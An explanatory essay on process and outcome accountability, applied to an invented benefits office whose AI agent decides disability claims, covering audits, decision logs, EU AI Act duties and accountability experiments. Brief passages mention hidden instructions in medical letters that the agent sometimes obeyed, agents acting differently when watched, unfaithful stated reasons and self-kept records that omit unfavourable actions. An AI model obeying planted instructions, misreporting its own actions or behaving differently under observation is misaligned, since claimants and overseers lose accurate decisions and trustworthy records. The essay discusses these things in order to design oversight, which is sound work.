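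Critics have mostly judged intelligence agencies by single results. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for connecting too much when the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction. An agency can respond each time by changing how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. It then makes fewer errors of the kind that caused the last scandal and more of the opposite kind, without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

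The calibration table for the benefits agent shows the same effect. Suppose the office leaves the agent as it is and changes only the stated chance at which it approves a claim. Among the 1,000 claimants whom the panel examined, the errors would be:

| Agent approves at a stated chance of | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 52 | 232 | 284 |
| 70% or more | 104 | 184 | 288 |
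| 90% | 220 | 100 | 320 |

After a newspaper story about fraud, the office might move from the middle row to the bottom one. After a story about a dying man who was refused, it might move to the top one. Either move would look like a response, but the agent would be no better at recognising disability. Tetlock and Mellers recommend measuring that ability separately from the choice of which error to avoid. A forecasting tournament later provided some evidence on whether rating analysts on method makes them more accurate.

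### How each system goes wrong

Supporters of process accountability argue that people learn to manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of deliveries and paying early for services, which cost the company money. Analysts could similarly make themselves look more accurate by predicting more easy events or by claiming that their wrong predictions were right except for the timing.

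Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people can manipulate procedures just as well. Analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous, and reviewers who think alike may miss each other's mistakes or dismiss a dissenter as careless. A record of accurate predictions would protect the dissenter. Tetlock and Mellers list seven objections to scoring accuracy, but also report the reply that a rough measure with known faults is much better than none.

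People's choice between judging by reasons and judging by results often depends on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe a survey in which American managers tended to want strict outcome tests for groups they distrusted. Liberal managers wanted them for companies' hiring of minorities, and conservatives wanted them for schoolteachers. When the managers read that people had cheated on such a test, they blamed the test if they trusted the group and otherwise blamed the group. Trust may affect arguments about AI in a similar way, since someone who distrusts AI companies has grounds to dismiss well-written reasons and demand results.

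Some banks combine the two tests by rewarding traders for profits made within limits on risk. A trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can be fired. According to Patil and colleagues, such combinations often disappoint because people with two competing goals tend to concentrate on one. Fixed limits may avoid part of this problem, because extra profit can never make up for breaking one. A benefits office could reward the supplier of its agent for accuracy but give no credit for accuracy gained by using a claimant's nationality.

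### What changes when the decider can be copied

These theories are about people, and nobody can put a person back in the position they were in before they decided. But the benefits office can rerun its AI agent on the same claim as often as it likes, which makes several of the theories' conditions easier to meet.

When an AI agent decides claims, software can log every step, so the office can watch the work without an extra layer of supervisors. The office could also measure some results in advance by running each new version of the agent on the files of the 1,000 claimants whom the panel examined, and comparing its answers with the panel's before it decides any live claims. Refusing claims like those would then come closer to production work. But the test would lose much of its value if the developer had trained the agent on those files, or if new claims involved illnesses that the panel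 rarely saw.

Rerunning a claim is less informative without such an answer to compare against. If the agent refuses the same person in 97 of 100 runs, the office knows that the agent is consistent, but not whether the claimant can work.

Copying the agent also gives some protection against hindsight. A court cannot make Trans Union's directors forget how the sale ended, but the office can rerun the original agent on the original file, without the scan that arrived a year later. It can also give that file to doctors who don't know what happened next. This works only if the office has kept the exact version of the agent, its instructions and the documents it used.

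The economic arguments apply less neatly to AI agents. An AI agent needs no extra pay for bearing risk, so judging it by noisy results isn't unfair to it, although the company that pays for its errors still bears that risk. Holmström's point about evidence still applies, because a skipped letter can reveal more about the agent's method than one approval that went wrong. Prat's problem could arise during training, when developers reward some answers over others. If the people grading the answers can't see the results and prefer the recommendation they expected, they may train the agent to conform. The office could look for a related problem by running the same claims with and without signs that someone will check the answer, but this works only if the agent can't recognise which claims are tests.

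Selection and shared norms, Ouchi's solution for research laboratories, need the most adjustment for AI agents. The office can test an agent far more thoroughly than it could test a job applicant, and every copy will have passed the same test. But Ouchi thought shared norms could not survive high staff turnover, and a software update can replace all of the office's decision-makers overnight. The office would then have to repeat all its tests on the new version.

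Copies of the agent also tend to share their faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three doctors who examine a claimant separately. If a hundred copies all misread the same hospital's date format, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and the office may repeat the error in every claim from that hospital.

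## The case for recording each decision and auditing the system

When every copy of an AI agent has the same fault, someone reviewing one claim at a time may take months to notice it, but a single repair then fixes every copy. Several proposals from 2026 therefore amount to hybrid accountability, in which the organisation records how the agent reached each decision and someone else tests the whole system, partly against results. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo worked out the fullest version, for government agencies, in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

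### Why courts came to review procedure

Caputo blames the courts' retreat from reviewing the substance of decisions on what he calls the "capability-accountability trap": the more expert a government's work becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to judge.

His history begins in 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission because judges and legislators could not work out fair railway freight rates themselves. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on leaving the Commission's conclusions alone while checking that it had enough evidence and had followed fair procedures. Congress extended similar checks to most agencies in 1946, after New Deal programmes had used statistics to make decisions about millions of people. By the 1980s the disputes involved computer models of air pollution, and Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted "When I get so confused, I go with the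 agency" during one such case.

Judges also show restraint because Congress gave these decisions to agencies, not only because they are difficult. Even a judge who understood the science perfectly would have a reason not to set the pollution limit herself, and better tools for checking an agency's work would not remove that reason.

### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo would require an agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. He would therefore require more detail where the stakes are higher, and a tool that sorts incoming post would need very little. The table lists the dossier's nine parts, with entries that the invented benefits office might write.

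| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Role in decisions | The agent decides claims alone, and an official reads only the ones it flags. |
| Data | The developer trained the agent on past decisions, few of which involved long COVID. |
| Performance | A panel of doctors agreed with 71% of its decisions. Error rates for each age group follow. |
| Stress tests | Testers hid instructions in medical letters, and the agent obeyed them in 3 of 200 attempts. |
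| Monitoring | The office investigates if the monthly refusal rate moves by more than two percentage points. |
| Available explanations | The agent gives reasons and cites documents. Nobody has confirmed that the reasons are faithful. |
| Changes | Version 4 replaced version 3 in March to correct misread dates. |
| Responsible people | The head of disability claims can suspend the agent. |
| Supplier's terms | Auditors may run the agent, but the supplier keeps its training data secret. |

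The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so people who challenge a decision could use it against the agency. A claimant with long COVID might argue that the office knew about the gap in the data and did nothing. If a supplier objected that the dossier would reveal trade secrets, the court and the claimant's experts could see the material in confidence. Caputo thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights.

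### When an update amounts to a new rule

Suppose the developer updates the agent, and the new version gives less weight to claimants' descriptions of their own pain. The eligibility rules haven't changed, but some people who would have qualified in May no longer qualify in June. Caputo argues that such an update changes the rule in practice, so the agency should not make it silently. He compares it to an American doctrine that requires an agency to invite new comments if its final rule differs so much from its proposal that nobody could have anticipated the change.

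He calls this test the "material-model-change trigger". An update would count as material if it substantially changed how many people the system approves, which factors drive its decisions, or how it treats particular groups. A new model architecture might also count. For a material update, the agency would update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects, which is quicker than the full consultation that American law requires for most new rules. Minor updates would need only an entry in the list of changes.

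An update can significantly change who is refused without changing the refusal rate. Suppose the office runs the old and new versions on last year's 10,000 claims, and each version refuses 4,000. The two versions decide 700 claims differently, with the new version refusing 350 that the old one approved and approving 350 that the old one refused. An office that watched only the totals would report no change. The office would also need to know how often the old version's decisions differ between runs. If two runs of the old version differ on 650 claims, the update has probably changed little.

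### Why Caputo would have courts rely on audits

A court could instead ask the agency to explain each AI decision, much as it now asks officials for their reasons. Caputo rejects this as the main safeguard because it encourages agencies to find a justification afterwards that may not match what produced the output. Even an explanation far more convincing than ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants would not show that the system works.

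He proposes "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had an independent party verify that it met set standards. Agencies that skipped these steps would face closer scrutiny. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

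Agencies would need their own audit units, but Caputo expects these to miss the same problems as the teams they review. He would add outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending and programmes for Congress. A central office would look most closely at systems that affect many people or make high-stakes decisions.

The presumption should not extend to an individual claimant's file, since an agent that passes its audit may still have misread her medical letter. Caputo wants agencies to give every refused claimant individual reasons, because she needs them to appeal. He recommends checking the documents cited in those reasons against the file and testing whether the stated factors change the system's decisions in similar cases. Under his plan, courts would not treat the reasons as proof that the system is reliable.

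Caputo also considers what a court should do when a system fails. If a flaw affected only some of the decisions, cancelling all of them could leave thousands of people waiting for a new decision they did not need, so the court might let the decisions stand while the agency repairs the system. But if the system had systematically refused people who qualified, the court might have to cancel its decisions.

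### Caputo's test for whether his plan fails

The dossier adds a new set of procedures to a system that Caputo thinks already has too many. He accepts this and gives a condition under which his plan would fail. If *C*(*x*) is the cost of overseeing a system of complexity *x*, then

*C*(*x*) / *x* must fall as *x* grows.

Audits can become more expensive as systems become more complex, but their cost must rise more slowly than the complexity. Otherwise, he writes, the dossier is just another layer of procedure. He expects audits to meet this condition because checking work is usually cheaper than doing it, and because auditors can automate their tests and reuse them on other systems. Real results can also show whether the audits are any good.

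Suppose an audit of the disability agent costs €200,000 a year. The office then has the agent decide housing and childcare claims too, which makes its work about three times as complex. If the audit then costs €350,000, the plan meets the condition, but at €600,000 it doesn't. Giving the agent more disability claims would not test the condition, because that spreads the cost of one audit over more decisions without making the system more complex. The condition is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of complexity. Frequent updates could also raise the cost, since each material change requires new tests.

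Caputo also hopes, more speculatively, that reviewers will be able to examine an AI's real reasoning, which they cannot do with an official's. Researchers can measure what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind a language model, and in the field of interpretability they try to make sense of those measurements. A reviewer might one day be able to tell whether a model had considered an objection or only mentioned it, or recognise an internal pattern associated with deception, and courts could then rely less on paperwork.

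He acknowledges that current techniques give only limited insight into large models, but nothing in the dossier depends on better techniques. He would also keep some procedures whatever researchers discover, because consultations give people a say as well as helping to catch mistakes.

### Regulation that makes firms plan and check

Caputo describes deference to audit as similar to management-based regulation. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory of this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires each firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them, and check that the plan works, but does not prescribe a method or set a target for results.

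American food safety rules, for example, require a seafood processor to work out where contamination could occur, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor them, and keep records. A cannery and a company that smokes salmon will write different plans. Inspectors then check whether each plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based regulation where firms differ too much for a single method to suit them all and where results are hard to measure. Ouchi's solution to a similar problem in research laboratories was to rely on the scientists' shared norms. Management-based regulation instead requires the organisation to produce evidence. It suits AI agents fairly well, because a benefits office and a hospital need different precautions, and both may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

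It also gives the firm a lot of control over its own examination. An office that didn't think to test for hidden instructions in medical letters would leave that test out of its plan, and an inspector who only compared the office's conduct with its plan would find nothing wrong. Regulators can reduce this risk by making some tests compulsory, as Caputo does with the parts of his dossier.

### What the record of an agent's decision should hold

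An audit of the system still needs evidence from individual decisions. The office in the example would have to be able to reconstruct what the agent knew, what it was allowed to do and what happened afterwards.

| What to record | Entry for one refusal | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact documents that the agent received | Logging software |
| Criteria | That day's eligibility rules and the agent's instructions | Logging software |
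| Authority | The official who owns the agent, and the decisions it may make alone | The official |
| Actions | Opened two reports, searched the rules, issued the refusal | Logging software |
| Stated reasons | The claimant can do desk work, according to the March report | The agent, in a statement that the software stores |
| Human overrides | None, or the change an official made and why | The official |
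| Later results | A tribunal overturned the refusal seven months later | The appeals team |

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends a "decision journal" that records an agent's inputs, the policies that applied, its reasoning, its actions, and any approvals or corrections by people. In the paper's example, an agent answers customers' emails. After it drafts a message, a language model decides whether the draft is ready for a person to approve and gives a reason, which the journal keeps. A reviewer can compare that reason with the time when the software recorded the draft. The example is an illustration and provides no evidence about whether journals improve decisions.

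A journal is less useful if someone can edit it after a complaint. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log that reveals such changes. The software computes a hash for each entry, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. It then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four entries, in simplified form,

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

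where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the entries and *H* combines two hashes into one. An auditor who has kept a copy of the root can check the third entry by computing its hash and combining it with *h*₄ and then with *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). If the result matches the root, nobody has changed the entry. In a log of 10,000 entries, this takes only 14 extra hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. Zhang's system handled about 400 actions a second, far more than the benefits office would need.

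Someone with full control of the computer could rewrite the log's entries and compute a new root. The office could guard against this by sending the root to its auditor every day. The log also has no separate field for reasons. It records who acted, what they did, what they acted on, the content involved and the time, so it could prove that the agent opened a specialist's letter but not show whether the letter affected the decision.

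In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with who is responsible. They argue that an agent keeps following its instructions after the person who wrote them has moved to another job. They propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but warn that a company selling control tools commissioned it.

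Under their rules, the system that watches an agent, never the agent itself, must record what the agent did. An agent that kept its own record could leave out or misdescribe whatever would count against it. The benefits agent's reasons still belong in the file, but only as its own statement, since the reasons a model gives can leave out what influenced its decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to answer for each consequential decision, including the decision to let an agent run. That person's record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and what happened next. If things went badly, reviewers would judge the decision rather than the result. They warn that judging by results leads some surgeons to keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

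### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

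The benefits agent would count as high-risk, so the office would have to keep its logs. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for both providers and deployers of standalone systems.

These logs alone would not be reasoned records. Article 12 requires events to be logged, and an office might comply with a list of the files the agent opened and the time of each refusal. Technical standards may eventually settle how much detail is enough, but most are unfinished. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

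Six months is also too short for the benefits office, which could lawfully delete the logs of a wrong approval before its two-year review revealed the mistake. By contrast, the Act makes providers keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in 2030 might therefore know how the developer designed the agent but not what the agent did with a particular claim. The office should keep each log until the review and any appeal are over, although data protection law would require it to justify storing medical information for that long.

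### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

The largest recent commitment to outside audits comes from AI developers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters report of 4 December published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

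The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and meet the deadline before anyone had examined a model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues explain why an auditor may have little power even after finishing an audit. Bank supervisors do not depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay. They can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. An auditor who is hired by the company and can only write a report lacks these powers. By Bovens's definition, a report that cannot lead to consequences is not yet accountability.

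The planned controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and stop them from unexpectedly entering computer systems. These controls matter to anyone who uses the models, but they would not show whether the benefits agent interprets disability rules correctly. A model might meet the auditor's safety standards and still judge claims badly, perhaps because the office gave it outdated rules. The office needs an audit of its own agent, using the instructions and files the agent works with.

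### The design in the benefits office

In the benefits office, the combined design might work as follows.

| When | What happens | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before each letter goes out | Software saves the record and checks that every document the agent cites is in the file, with the right date | A claims official corrects any fault |
| Every month | Reviewers compare a random sample of records with the files, without knowing how any appeal ended | The agent's owner repairs faults and reopens affected claims |
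| Every quarter | Doctors examine a random sample of claimants, including people the agent refused | The outside auditor reports error rates to the ministry |
| Months or years later | Staff add appeal decisions and two-year reviews to the original records | The auditor looks for errors that the earlier checks missed |

The reviewers do not see the appeal results, which protects them from outcome bias. The auditor uses the results to judge the agent across many claims, not to decide whether it handled any one claim carefully.

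Suppose the reviewers read 100 records in May and find four with the wrong date for a medical report. All four reports came from the same hospital, but the reviewers can't tell from the sample who else was affected. Because the software saved the inputs for every claim, the office can search them and find 140 refusals based on reports from that hospital. It reopens all 140 and reverses 35, including 30 for people who never appealed. An office that recorded only a sample of its decisions would have found the fault but not most of these people. If it had kept complete records but never examined them, it would probably have learned of the fault only from an appeal.

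The office also needs to decide in advance what results would make it stop letting the agent refuse claims alone. The ministry might set the limit at 30%, so that the agent loses this power if doctors find that more than 30% of the refused claimants in the quarterly sample qualified. Officials would then make any refusals themselves until a repaired version passed the same test. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the office to explain away a bad quarter, although the ministry still has to choose a figure and allow for chance variation in the sample.

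### Whether this is only more paperwork

One objection is that an office could fill in every field and change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on research showing that organisations adopt procedures to look respectable without changing what they do. A named owner may sign without reading, and a committee may meet without influencing anything.

The objection about cost is easier to answer than the one about lack of effect. Software can save the inputs and actions automatically. If reviewers spent fifteen minutes on each of 400 sampled records a year, the work would take 100 hours, compared with about 670 hours for checking every refusal letter. The doctors' examinations would cost far more, but they would produce evidence about results.

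There is some evidence that compulsory planning can change what organisations do. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states with pollution-planning laws cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write such plans but not to carry them out. However, American factories also had to publish their releases every year, so the finding is weaker support for a planning rule where nobody measures the results.

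The weight given to the records also matters. Suppose the office pays the agent's supplier according to the weighted score for hybrid accountability, where *P* is the share of sampled records without a fault and *R* is the share of decisions that the doctors agree with. At first *P* is 95% and *R* is 71%. The supplier then raises *P* to 100% but lets *R* fall to 55%.

| Weight on process | Score at first | Score after the change |
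|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

With the higher weight, the supplier earns more when its paperwork improves and its decisions get worse. The lower weight removes that reward, but only if the office measures *R*, including for the people it refused.

The office can also test whether anyone uses the records. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask it to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and to show that it has either used its power to stop the agent or tested that power under independent observation. An auditor could also slip twenty deliberately faulty records into the monthly sample. If the reviewers pass eighteen of them, they aren't reading the records properly.

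## Whether people decide better when they answer for process or for results

Officials who know that an auditor will test their reviews may read the records more carefully. Whether they also judge claims better could depend on whether they answer for their process or their results. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of accountability in experiments since the early 1990s, mostly with students. In the early experiments, people did better when they answered for process, but in the largest experiment to date, which lasted ten months, they did better when they answered for results.

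### Early experiments that favoured process

People who have lost money on a project often put in more to rescue it, which psychologists call escalating commitment. In 1992, Simonson and Staw found that people put less new money into a failing project when they expected to justify how they decided than when they expected to answer for the result. This seems plausible because someone who must answer for a loss has a reason to gamble on recovering it.

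The finding became one of the best-known arguments for process accountability, but it may not be real. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, and it failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found no effect.

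In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to estimate probabilities. According to Sluga's 2021 dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, people who answered for their process gave more accurate estimates than people who answered for their results. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that answering for process did not improve overall accuracy compared with answering for neither. It improved calibration in one experiment, and in another it helped people tell likely events from unlikely ones. People who had to explain their process also used irrelevant information more often.

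Process accountability may also discourage selfishness. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people invested money for someone else. They could choose risky options that would probably earn them a profit but lose their client money. People who expected to explain how they had decided chose these options less often than people who expected to explain the result.

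Patil and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about real workplaces from such experiments. Experimenters typically promised the process group an interview about their thinking, while the outcome group often got only a bonus for correct answers. The process group may have done better because someone seemed interested in their views. Experimenters also rarely told that group what a good process was, so participants had to think broadly enough to satisfy almost any listener. In an office with an official checklist, people might just follow it. Sluga describes a later experiment in which the process group had to follow a specific standard that did not suit the task, and the outcome group did better.

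### Simple and complex judgements

In 2011, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga asked whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. They used simpler tasks, in which each piece of information added a fixed amount to the right answer, and more complex ones, in which the effect of one piece depended on the others.

Disability claims can involve both kinds of judgement. An official might add ten points for a bad back and ten for weak hands, then compare the total with a pass mark. But someone whose bad back stops them standing for long may manage a desk job, and someone with weak hands may manage as a museum guard, while someone with both problems may be unable to do either job. Adding the points would then understate the problems' combined effect.

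Process accountability produced more accurate judgements than outcome accountability in the simple tasks, but not in the complex ones. The researchers suggested that people who expect to explain themselves try harder to work out a rule and apply it consistently, which helps when a simple rule gives the right answer but helps less when people do better by remembering similar cases. Hoffmann and colleagues report that accuracy was about the same in the complex tasks, although Patil and colleagues describe outcome accountability as better there.

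Hoffmann and colleagues tested the explanation with drawings of imaginary bugs. In Berlin, 144 people estimated how poisonous each bug was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots, and saw the right answer after every estimate. The effects of these features were multiplied together, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up points. One group had to justify 20 randomly chosen estimates out of their 250 practice ones, well enough for a stranger to reach the same figure. In Basel, another 110 people did a version in which the effects were added together.

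The researchers expected justification to push people towards rules, which should have hurt them in the first version and helped them in the second. But in both versions, people who justified their estimates were no more or less accurate than people who did not, and they used much the same strategies. The only difference was that they became slightly less confident just after writing a justification. People who wrote more informative justifications weren't noticeably more accurate either, so a reader could not have used the justifications to pick out the best judges.

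This experiment had no group that answered only for results. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have found a gap because outcome accountability made people's decisions worse, not because process accountability made them better. But they paid everyone for accurate estimates, so all their participants were answering for results to some extent. 20 justifications in 250 estimates may also have been too few to change anyone's habits.

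### The forecasting tournament

The largest experiment was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2017. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to answer for process, for results or for both. Some volunteers worked alone and others in teams. Between August 2014 and June 2015, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

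All 1,850 participants first took the same 90-minute forecasting course. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before, to update their forecasts as news came in and to review their mistakes. The outcome group was then free to use or ignore this advice. The experiment therefore did not compare people who had a method with people who had none.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened:

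Brier score = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to option *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that option happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives option A a 75% chance and option B a 25% chance, and A happens. The score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If B had happened, the score would have been 1.125.

Forecasters get the best score on average by giving their honest opinion. Someone who believes A has a 75% chance can expect to score 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375 by saying so. Claiming to be certain of A would give an expected score of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is worse because lower scores are better.

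Half of each person's process score came from four measures that had correlated with accuracy in the first three years of the tournament: how often people updated each forecast, how many links they put in their justifications, how many news stories they opened and how many longer comments they wrote. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied what the course taught. About eleven people rated each justification, without seeing its author's name or forecast. The hybrid group's evaluation gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

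The researchers compared the groups by scoring the daily average of each group's forecasts. They also counted how often a reader changed a forecast after seeing a justification.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings of a justification that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
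| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

On a question with two options, someone who always gave 63% to the option that happened would score 0.28, and someone who always gave it 59% would score 0.33. The gap is real but modest, and it was smaller for individuals. The typical person in the process group scored only about 0.02 worse than the typical person in the outcome group, and a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. Individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

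Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, while people were still learning the task. The outcome group's later advantage suggests that people who answered for results learned more from them. Everyone found out what had happened, but only the outcome and hybrid groups received accuracy scores during the season.

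People who reported using the course's advice more often were more accurate in every group. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use it, did worst. The researchers think this group stuck too closely to standard practice when the world changed. Another possibility is that careful people naturally read more news and add more links, but rewarding people for links does not make them careful. However, the researchers described the scoring only in general terms and did not reveal the four measures, so forecasters could not easily have chased them.

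The process group wrote the most persuasive justifications. When readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved 85% of the time, but they gained no more from the process group's justifications than from anyone else's. An organisation that needs its staff to learn from each other might still prefer justifications that more people act on. The result is less reassuring for a reviewer who treats persuasive reasons as a sign of an accurate forecaster, because the process group made the least accurate forecasts.

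A separate group that was not accountable for process or results scored 0.41, much worse than the others. We can't tell from this how much accountability helps, because the researchers recruited that group separately, through press coverage of the tournament, instead of assigning people to it at random from the same pool. They also gave it no training. That probably doesn't explain its poor score, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for results scored 0.27, but the people who joined may have differed in other ways.

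The comparison between process and results is more reliable because people were assigned to the groups at random, though it tested only one way of scoring process. Better guidelines, or more detailed feedback on how to follow them, might have closed the gap. More people also dropped out of the process group. Among those who worked alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

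### What happens when researchers combine the experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments from seven papers, including the tournament. They expressed the difference in performance between the two kinds of accountability in standard deviations, to average results from very different tasks. A positive number means people performed better under process accountability, and a negative number means they performed better under outcome accountability.

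| Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.03 | 96% |
| Six with complex tasks | −0.48 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 92% |
| Three with simple tasks | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 84% |

Overall, the difference between process and outcome accountability was close to zero. People did better under outcome accountability in complex tasks and much better under process accountability in simple ones. Sharon and colleagues suggest that having to explain every step of a hard task overloads people, while having to explain an easy one stops them from rushing it.

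The last column is a reason for caution. It estimates how much of the variation between experiments reflects real differences rather than chance. The estimate stayed very high even after the researchers split the tasks by complexity, so something else must also affect which kind of accountability works better. The narrow confidence intervals appear to leave out most of this variation.

The split between simple and complex tasks is also debatable. Two doctoral students in nursing rated the tasks for complexity and agreed closely, but they gave inventing new products the lowest possible score, and few managers would call that simple. The simple group has only three experiments, so moving one could change the result a lot.

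The paper's table of experiments also contains mistakes. It lists the same numbers, 207 people under outcome accountability and 215 under process accountability, for two unrelated studies, the forecasting tournament and a computer simulation that Davis and colleagues ran in 2007. The numbers are for the tournament forecasters who worked alone, but the table reverses them, since 215 answered for results and 207 for process. For another experiment, the table lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which would have made a comparison impossible. The table's rows add up to 1,362 people, while the text gives a total of 1,080.

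The mistakes may not have affected the averages. The published confidence interval for complex tasks fits a sample of about 90 people, the number listed for the simulation's other entry. If the calculation had included 422 people for the simulation, the interval should have been narrower. The journal's page showed no correction in March 2026, and without one, readers cannot be sure which numbers the researchers used.

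A later study of nurses found the opposite pattern. Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, surveyed 105 nurses at an Israeli hospital after each of three shifts. The nurses reported how complex their work had been, how much care they had missed, and whether they had expected to explain their decisions or their results. Nurses who felt more accountable for results reported missing less care when the work was simple, while those who felt more accountable for their decisions reported missing less care when it was complex.

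Suliman and colleagues had predicted this result, although two of them had also written the meta-analysis that found the reverse. Their study took place in a real workplace, but the nurses rated themselves, the researchers did not control what the nurses answered for, and the effects were small. The study is weak evidence against the meta-analysis, but it is another reason not to base a benefits office's rule on whether a claim looks simple or complex.

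### When results arrive quickly and when they never do

The tournament is good evidence that people can learn from results, even when chance plays a large part. But its conditions were unusually favourable. Every question had a definite answer by an agreed date, and forecasters in the outcome group received new accuracy scores about three times a month, so they could notice a mistake one month and forecast differently the next.

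Fast feedback may not be enough if the task is mostly luck. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

Officials who decide disability claims get much less feedback than the forecasters did, especially on their refusals. If the office judged them on the errors that came to light, they might learn the wrong lesson.

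Suppose officials decide the office's 10,000 yearly claims as accurately as the AI agent did in the panel's sample. They approve 6,000, including 1,840 people who do not qualify, and wrongly refuse 1,040. The two-year review finds all the wrong approvals, while one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins. The officials then start refusing 2,000 of the less certain claimants they used to approve, and 1,160 of those 2,000 qualify.

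| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, all found at the review | 1,840 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals found through appeals | 104 | 220 |
| Errors that the office sees | 1,944 | 1,220 |
| Wrong refusals that nobody finds | 936 | 1,980 |
| All errors | 2,880 | 3,200 |

The number of errors the office sees falls by more than a third, while the actual number rises. This can happen without anyone cheating, because officials who honestly try to learn from their record would conclude that they had been too generous.

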